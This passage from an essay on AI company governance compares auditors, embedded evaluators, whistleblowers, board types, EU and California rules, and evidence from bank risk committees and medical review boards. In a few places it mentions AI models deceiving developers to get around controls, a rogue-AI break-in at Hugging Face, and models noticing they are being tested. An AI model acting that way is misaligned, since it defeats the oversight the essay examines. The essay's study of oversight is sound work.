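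Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own procedures. They normally report to a committee of directors as well as to managers, which gives them some protection. They can compare randomly chosen log entries with the summary, which could have revealed that the contractors' filters were off. But they need enough technical knowledge to know which systems exist. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored also gave them no role.

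Outside auditors have seen how other companies work and depend less on any one manager. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting them choose their own measures, interview staff and change the scope of the audit when they find something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, while the public might get a shortened version. If managers instead hire the auditor, define the questions and summarise the answers, the board learns little beyond what the managers could have told it. The companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of December to choose their auditors, so their directors still have time to settle who will receive the full reports.

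Embedded evaluators work inside a company but remain employees of another organisation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to leave out some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people or competitors, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and share their reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

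*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are in a stronger position because a bank cannot ask them to leave.

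Gyges is right about embedded evaluators' independence and authority, but they are still a good source of information for a board. Anthropic discovered the January incident because it had to assemble transcripts for METR, before METR had investigated anything. Preparing for an outsider evidently made the company look in places that its own search had missed. Evaluators cannot replace a board, since they have no power to stop anything, but directors could make better use of them by inviting them to report in person, without managers in the room.

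Whistleblowers, employees who report problems outside the normal line of management, matter most when managers are responsible for the problem. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers to public safety. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not show a report to anyone accused in it. A quarter is a long time in AI development, so a board would do well to ask that urgent reports reach it immediately.

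A whistleblower may be mistaken or see only part of the situation, and some have grievances. The greater difficulty for a board is interpreting silence. A year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that employees are afraid. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said their former colleagues were afraid. Secrecy agreements can also keep employees silent. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing employees could have lost shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

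None of these channels is reliable alone, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check their sources. If managers describe a test as thorough and the embedded evaluators call it lightweight, board members can ask both to explain without first knowing who is right.

### Questions for a member who is not an engineer

Lay members can find out how strong the technical evidence is without judging it themselves, by putting these questions to managers or evaluators and asking for written answers.

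1. How many times did you run this test, how many different situations did it cover, and how many earlier series did you run? With the answers, a member can apply the rule of three and see whether the company kept testing until it got a clean result.
2. Will customers get exactly the model you tested, with the same instructions, tools and filters? If not, someone should list the differences and explain why each one does not matter.
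3. What result would have made you postpone the release, and did you write it down before the test? If no result would have changed the decision, the test was not part of it.
4. When you say the model cannot do this, who tried to make it succeed, for how long, and were they allowed to retrain it? A week's work by two people with a chat window is poor evidence that a determined attacker would fail.
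5. How often did the model mention that it might be in a test, and how did it behave on those occasions? A low number is only mildly reassuring, because a model does not write down everything that affects its behaviour.
6. What did the outside evaluators ask for and not receive? Members should also request the version of the report that the evaluators read, with a list of everything the company removed before publishing it.
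7. In the past year, what was the longest time between an incident and the day you discovered it? At Anthropic the honest answer would have been about seven months, and a board that knows this will give less weight to a quiet quarter.
8. Who in the company disagrees with this recommendation, and can we hear from them without their managers? If the answer is that nobody disagrees, a member can ask to meet the engineers who ran the tests anyway.
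9. If we approve this and it goes wrong, what will we see first, and who has the authority to switch the model off that night? The answer should include a name.

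## How do the kinds of board compare in accountability and effect?

A board can use good answers from managers only if it hears of a problem in time and has the power to act. Both conditions depend on the kind of board, as an invented case illustrates. Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Thursday. A week earlier, testers find that the model gives working help with an attack on a hospital's network in six of 200 attempts. The company's safety framework allows no more than one. Engineers add a filter over the weekend but have no time to repeat the test. The chief executive believes the filter has solved the problem and wants to launch on schedule.

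### One failed test, five boards

An advisory ethics board would probably learn of the test after the launch, if at all. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and a company rarely has a duty to call an extra one. If a worried manager consulted the members that weekend, they could recommend a delay, but the chief executive could launch anyway. The members could then resign, or publish their advice if their secrecy agreement allowed it. The company could drop them just as easily for good advice as for bad.

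A management committee would hear first, perhaps the same afternoon, and the launch may need its approval. But the chief executive can usually overrule it. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. The chief executive can also punish the members, and would probably punish them more for delaying a harmless model than for approving a dangerous one. Everyone can count the revenue lost to a delay, whereas members who approve a dangerous model share the blame with the person who wanted it released.

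A directors' safety committee with authority over releases could order managers to repeat the test with the filter on and wait for the result, but only if someone alerted the committee before Thursday. A chief executive who launched anyway would be defying the board and could lose the job. Shareholders can vote directors out for a bad decision or sue them, though they would rarely win if the directors had discussed the matter properly. People harmed by the model might sue the company, but they can't remove its directors.

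Anthropic's trust might know as much as the directors. Under the 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which Anthropic has since replaced, the trust received each deployment decision before the company acted on it, along with the report on safeguards and any feedback from staff and outsiders. But the trustees could not order a delay, and replacing directors who refused to act would probably take longer than a week. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed because its safety committee has a contractual right to approve safety decisions. An attorney general can also act against the foundation's directors, whereas hardly anyone can hold Anthropic's trustees to account.

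No external board can currently block the launch of a frontier model. A board like Meta's Oversight Board would hear the case as an appeal after launch. One built on Hassabis's plan might have had the model for weeks before launch and run the hospital test itself. If the board's authority came from a contract, the chief executive could launch despite the board's objection and pay damages. Under a statute, that launch would be illegal, and the statute could also specify who may dismiss the board's members or overturn their rulings.

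Of existing arrangements, a directors' committee is the most likely to stop this launch. If it fails, the most likely reason is that it learns of the failed test too late. A company could fix this with a rule that a failed test suspends the launch and goes to the committee within a day. The chief executive would then need the committee's consent to proceed and could not avoid its review by keeping quiet about the test.

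The table applies the four questions to each kind of board and adds what it is known to have done.

| Kind of board | Who appoints and removes members | What it can order | What it finds out, and when | To whom it answers | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | Usually the company | Nothing | What the company shares, often late | The company, and the public if it publishes | Axon dropped a social media tool but announced Taser drones after its board had voted against a smaller trial |
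| Management committee | Senior managers | Refusals and conditions, which the chief executive can usually reverse | The most, and first | The chief executive | Google's cloud committee turned down credit-scoring deals |
| Directors' safety committee | The full board | A delay or halt, if the board has delegated that power | Managers' reports and whatever else it demands | Shareholders and courts, plus attorneys general at OpenAI | OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays |
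| Trust or foundation | Its sitting members | A change of directors; at OpenAI, also a halt through the safety committee | What the company has agreed to send | Attorneys general for the foundation, almost nobody for the trust | OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman and took him back four days later |
| External board | Itself or its trustees; in some proposals a government | Whatever a contract or law allows | Whatever a contract or law secures | The public, and a regulator or court if the law provides for one | Meta's board has made over 200 binding decisions on posts, none on releasing a model |

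The last column covers what boards have done more than what they have prevented. The accounts of the management committees' refusals and OpenAI's two delays also come from people inside those bodies.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the European market. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

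The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the most detailed rules on who must do what inside an AI company. Measure 8.1 requires companies to assign four jobs: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The Commission will presume that a company complies if it allocates the jobs as follows.

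- Oversight goes to a committee of the directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another "suitable independent body".
- The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and has no responsibility for research or products.
- A head of internal audit or someone similar reports to the overseers on whether the system works, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

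Directors must also make sure that these people have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. But the measure does not require the overseers to have the power to stop a release. The chapter also does not define "suitable", so a company could try to satisfy the oversight rule with an advisory council.

The rules on reporting would probably have more effect on the invented launch. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it puts the model on the market. The chief executive could therefore launch on Thursday only if the company declared the risk acceptable, and it would have to defend that judgment in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include all relevant test results, a detailed justification, the conditions under which the justification would fail and how the company made the decision. The AI Office normally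 receives the report by the day of the launch, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The office can't approve the model in advance, but executives who know that an official will read about the six failures may be more willing to wait.

The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act now allows it to fine companies, but not their directors personally, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, but the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

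### California's SB 53

California's law requires much less of boards. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "internal governance practices". Developers may choose those practices, which need not include a directors' committee. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

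If the framework in the invented case forbids releasing a model that fails the hospital test, launching it would break the law. But the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The chief executive could try to relax the rule on Monday, launch on Thursday and explain the change three weeks later. A court might see this as evading the law, but no court has yet ruled on the question. A directors' committee could prevent this by insisting that no change take effect without its approval.

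The law gives more protection to members of a management committee. A company may not punish employees who handle the most serious safety risks for giving a well-founded warning of catastrophic danger to the attorney general, or to a manager who can correct the problem. If such an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Legislators removed this protection for contractors before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

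The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company in this category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

California's duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Most kinds of incident that a developer must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The European code asks for a report on a serious cyberattack within five days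 of the company learning that its model was involved, so neither system would have helped during the months when Anthropic had not noticed its own incident.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends their common approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. This is a reasonable argument for leaving technical thresholds to companies. It is less persuasive as a reason for not specifying who may approve a release, since that question changes much more slowly than the technology.

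### What securities law adds

Each year, a company listed on a US stock exchange must describe its board's role in overseeing risk. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 also requires it to identify any committee that oversees cybersecurity and explain how the committee learns of threats. The company must report a cyberattack on its systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to investors. A failed model test is not a cyberattack, so the company in the invented case might not have to report it.

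The most useful rule for an oversight board requires a company to disclose disagreements that lead directors to resign. If an executive knows that a director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations or policies, the company must publicly describe the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. A safety committee member who resigned over the hospital test could therefore get the objection into the public record even if the company wanted to keep it quiet. The rule does not cover advisers or trustees.

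Misleading investors is a separate offence. If a company tells investors it never releases models above its risk limits and then does so, shareholders who lose money when the truth comes out can sue. When a company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, buyers can also sue individual directors over false statements in the registration documents, unless the directors investigated with reasonable care. The SEC can fine people and bar them from serving as directors, and anyone who knowingly files false statements can face up to 20 years in prison. Large penalties for false claims about AI have been rare. In 2024, two investment firms paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

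These rules protect investors, and a company can satisfy them by disclosing a danger instead of reducing it. If the prospectus warns that models may cause serious harm, shareholders will find it harder to argue later that the company misled them.

### Did risk committees make banks safer?

No study has measured whether oversight boards make AI companies safer. The best evidence from another industry comes from banking, because many banks set up risk committees at different times and their share prices can be used to measure risk daily.

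In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; final version 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large US banks that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year using six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average.

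The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. Between 1995 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical method. Compared with the 4.7% average, that would be a loss of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis.

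This reduction is modest but useful, if the stronger controls caused it. Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls in the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The link between controls and risk held when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. But Ellul and Yerramilli could not fully rule out the possibility that banks became more cautious and improved their controls in the same year.

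The score also mixes the risk officer's standing with the committee's quality, so the study can't isolate the committees' effect. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but the banks still fared very differently in the crisis, so having the position was evidently not enough. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a directors' risk committee when it lost $6 billion on trades in London in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). A Senate inquiry later found that the traders' unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months.

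### When the law demanded a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a directors' risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. This created something closer to an experiment, because some banks already complied and others had to change.

Four economists compared the two groups before and after the change, in a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). For the committees, they also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it that had no committee. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. The new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, which chance alone could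 easily produce, and with significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear difference.

Jiang and Ji (2023) used the same law and a related method but concluded that the committees did reduce risk, especially when they were larger, had independent members and met more often. The most recent study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), found no reduction in risk at banks that the law had forced to set up a committee. But banks that had created one voluntarily before the law had lower risk, particularly if the members had risk-management expertise.

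Stulz and colleagues also interviewed people about how the committees work. They concluded that the committees actively monitor managers rather than merely approving their proposals, but that tasks required by regulators limit this monitoring. An AI safety committee could have the same problem if it spends most of its meetings confirming that the company has filed the right documents.

The finding about expertise seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. The kind of expert may explain the difference. Someone who has managed risk is trained to look for losses, while a former investment banker may be better at spotting profitable gambles. If so, an AI company would have reason to prefer a director who has investigated accidents or run safety tests over one who has launched products.

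Outside supervision may matter more than whether a committee exists. Yilmaz (2023) examined a 2018 law that relaxed oversight of many large US banks, using data from 2015 to early 2020. The affected banks became riskier, both individually and to the financial system. Their profits and market value also rose, so shareholders had little reason to object. The law changed several rules at once, so it is hard to know which one mattered.

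The committees that AI companies are now setting up under the White House accord or to satisfy the EU's code are the most like those at banks that complied only because they had to. The banking evidence gives little reason to expect much from such a committee alone. It gives somewhat more reason to expect results from a committee with real expertise and a senior risk officer, and from a regulator who checks on both. But these studies measured losses to banks and their shareholders, and an AI company could harm many people without its share price falling first.

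### Review committees in medicine

Research ethics committees can keep a study from starting, but there is little evidence on how much harm they prevent. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American committees. Most measured how the committees were organised, how long they took or how much they disagreed, and the studies offered very little evidence on whether the committees protected participants. A fair test would require letting some studies go ahead without review, which few people would consider ethical.

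Boards can disagree considerably about the same proposal. Lee Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study to committees at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One committee exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time. If every AI company has its own board and its own standards, a model that one board blocks might easily pass at another company.

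Ethics committees in the United States answer to a federal office that can suspend research. In 2001 a healthy young volunteer died in an asthma experiment that a committee at Johns Hopkins University had approved. The office suspended nearly all the university's federally funded studies on people and let them resume only under conditions. This gave other universities a strong reason to take their own committees seriously. No AI regulator in the United States can take comparable action against a company whose board approves a dangerous model.

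Clinical trials often have a second kind of board, a data monitoring committee, which sees the results while the trial is still running, though the company paying for the trial usually doesn't. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the rest. The difference had crossed a limit set in advance, so the committee recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

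The committee could only recommend, but it had seen the deaths before the company did, and nobody could change the limit to suit the result. Pfizer would also have faced regulators and lawsuits if it had carried on. An AI company could copy part of this by fixing the pass mark beforehand and having testers send their results to an independent group at the same time as to managers. In the invented case, the group would have known about the six failures on the first Thursday. One successful example can't show how often such committees work, but it shows that advice can stop a very expensive project when the advisers have the evidence and the company has a lot to lose by ignoring them.

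### Who can overrule an independent board?

Each protection that keeps a company from controlling a board also makes a bad board harder to correct. Members who can't lose their seats over a decision are free to stop a dangerous model, but they can also be lazy or eccentric, or become friendly with the managers. Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, are the clearest case. Giving the company more control over them would defeat their purpose, so someone other than the company has to check them.

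Publication is the easiest check to impose on a board. A board that must publish its reasons, votes and evidence will find it harder to approve a model carelessly, and outsiders can notice if it treats similar cases differently. Some details would help attackers, so the board might publish its decision at once and the test results after the company has fixed the problem. But publication does little unless readers can act on what they learn. Axon reversed its drone plan after a public protest, but a dispute over how to test a model's virology capabilities will seldom lead to a protest.

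Fixed terms limit how long a poor appointee can do damage, but the limit can take years to apply. A member who stops reading the board papers in the first year of a six-year term could keep the seat for five more years. A board therefore also needs a way to remove members for neglect or corruption.

An appeal to an outside body is the only one of these checks that can correct a particular decision. For example, the SEC can overturn penalties imposed by FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. For AI, appeals would mostly come from companies contesting a halt, because the people endangered by a wrongful approval would usually not know about it. If only halts can be appealed, board members will learn that approval is the safer choice for them. A dissenting member or an outside evaluator who has seen the tests should therefore be able to appeal an approval.

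The appeal body also needs limits. If it repeated the whole assessment, it would in effect replace the board and would need the same experts. It could instead check whether the board had the relevant evidence, followed its own rules and gave reasons that fit the facts. Courts already ask such questions, and in the United States the president has less influence over them than over federal agencies. A court would have to decide quickly, though, and the model should stay unreleased in the meantime. If the deadline were two weeks, a company whose launch was wrongly blocked would wait no longer than the engineers in the invented case might need to repeat the hospital test properly.
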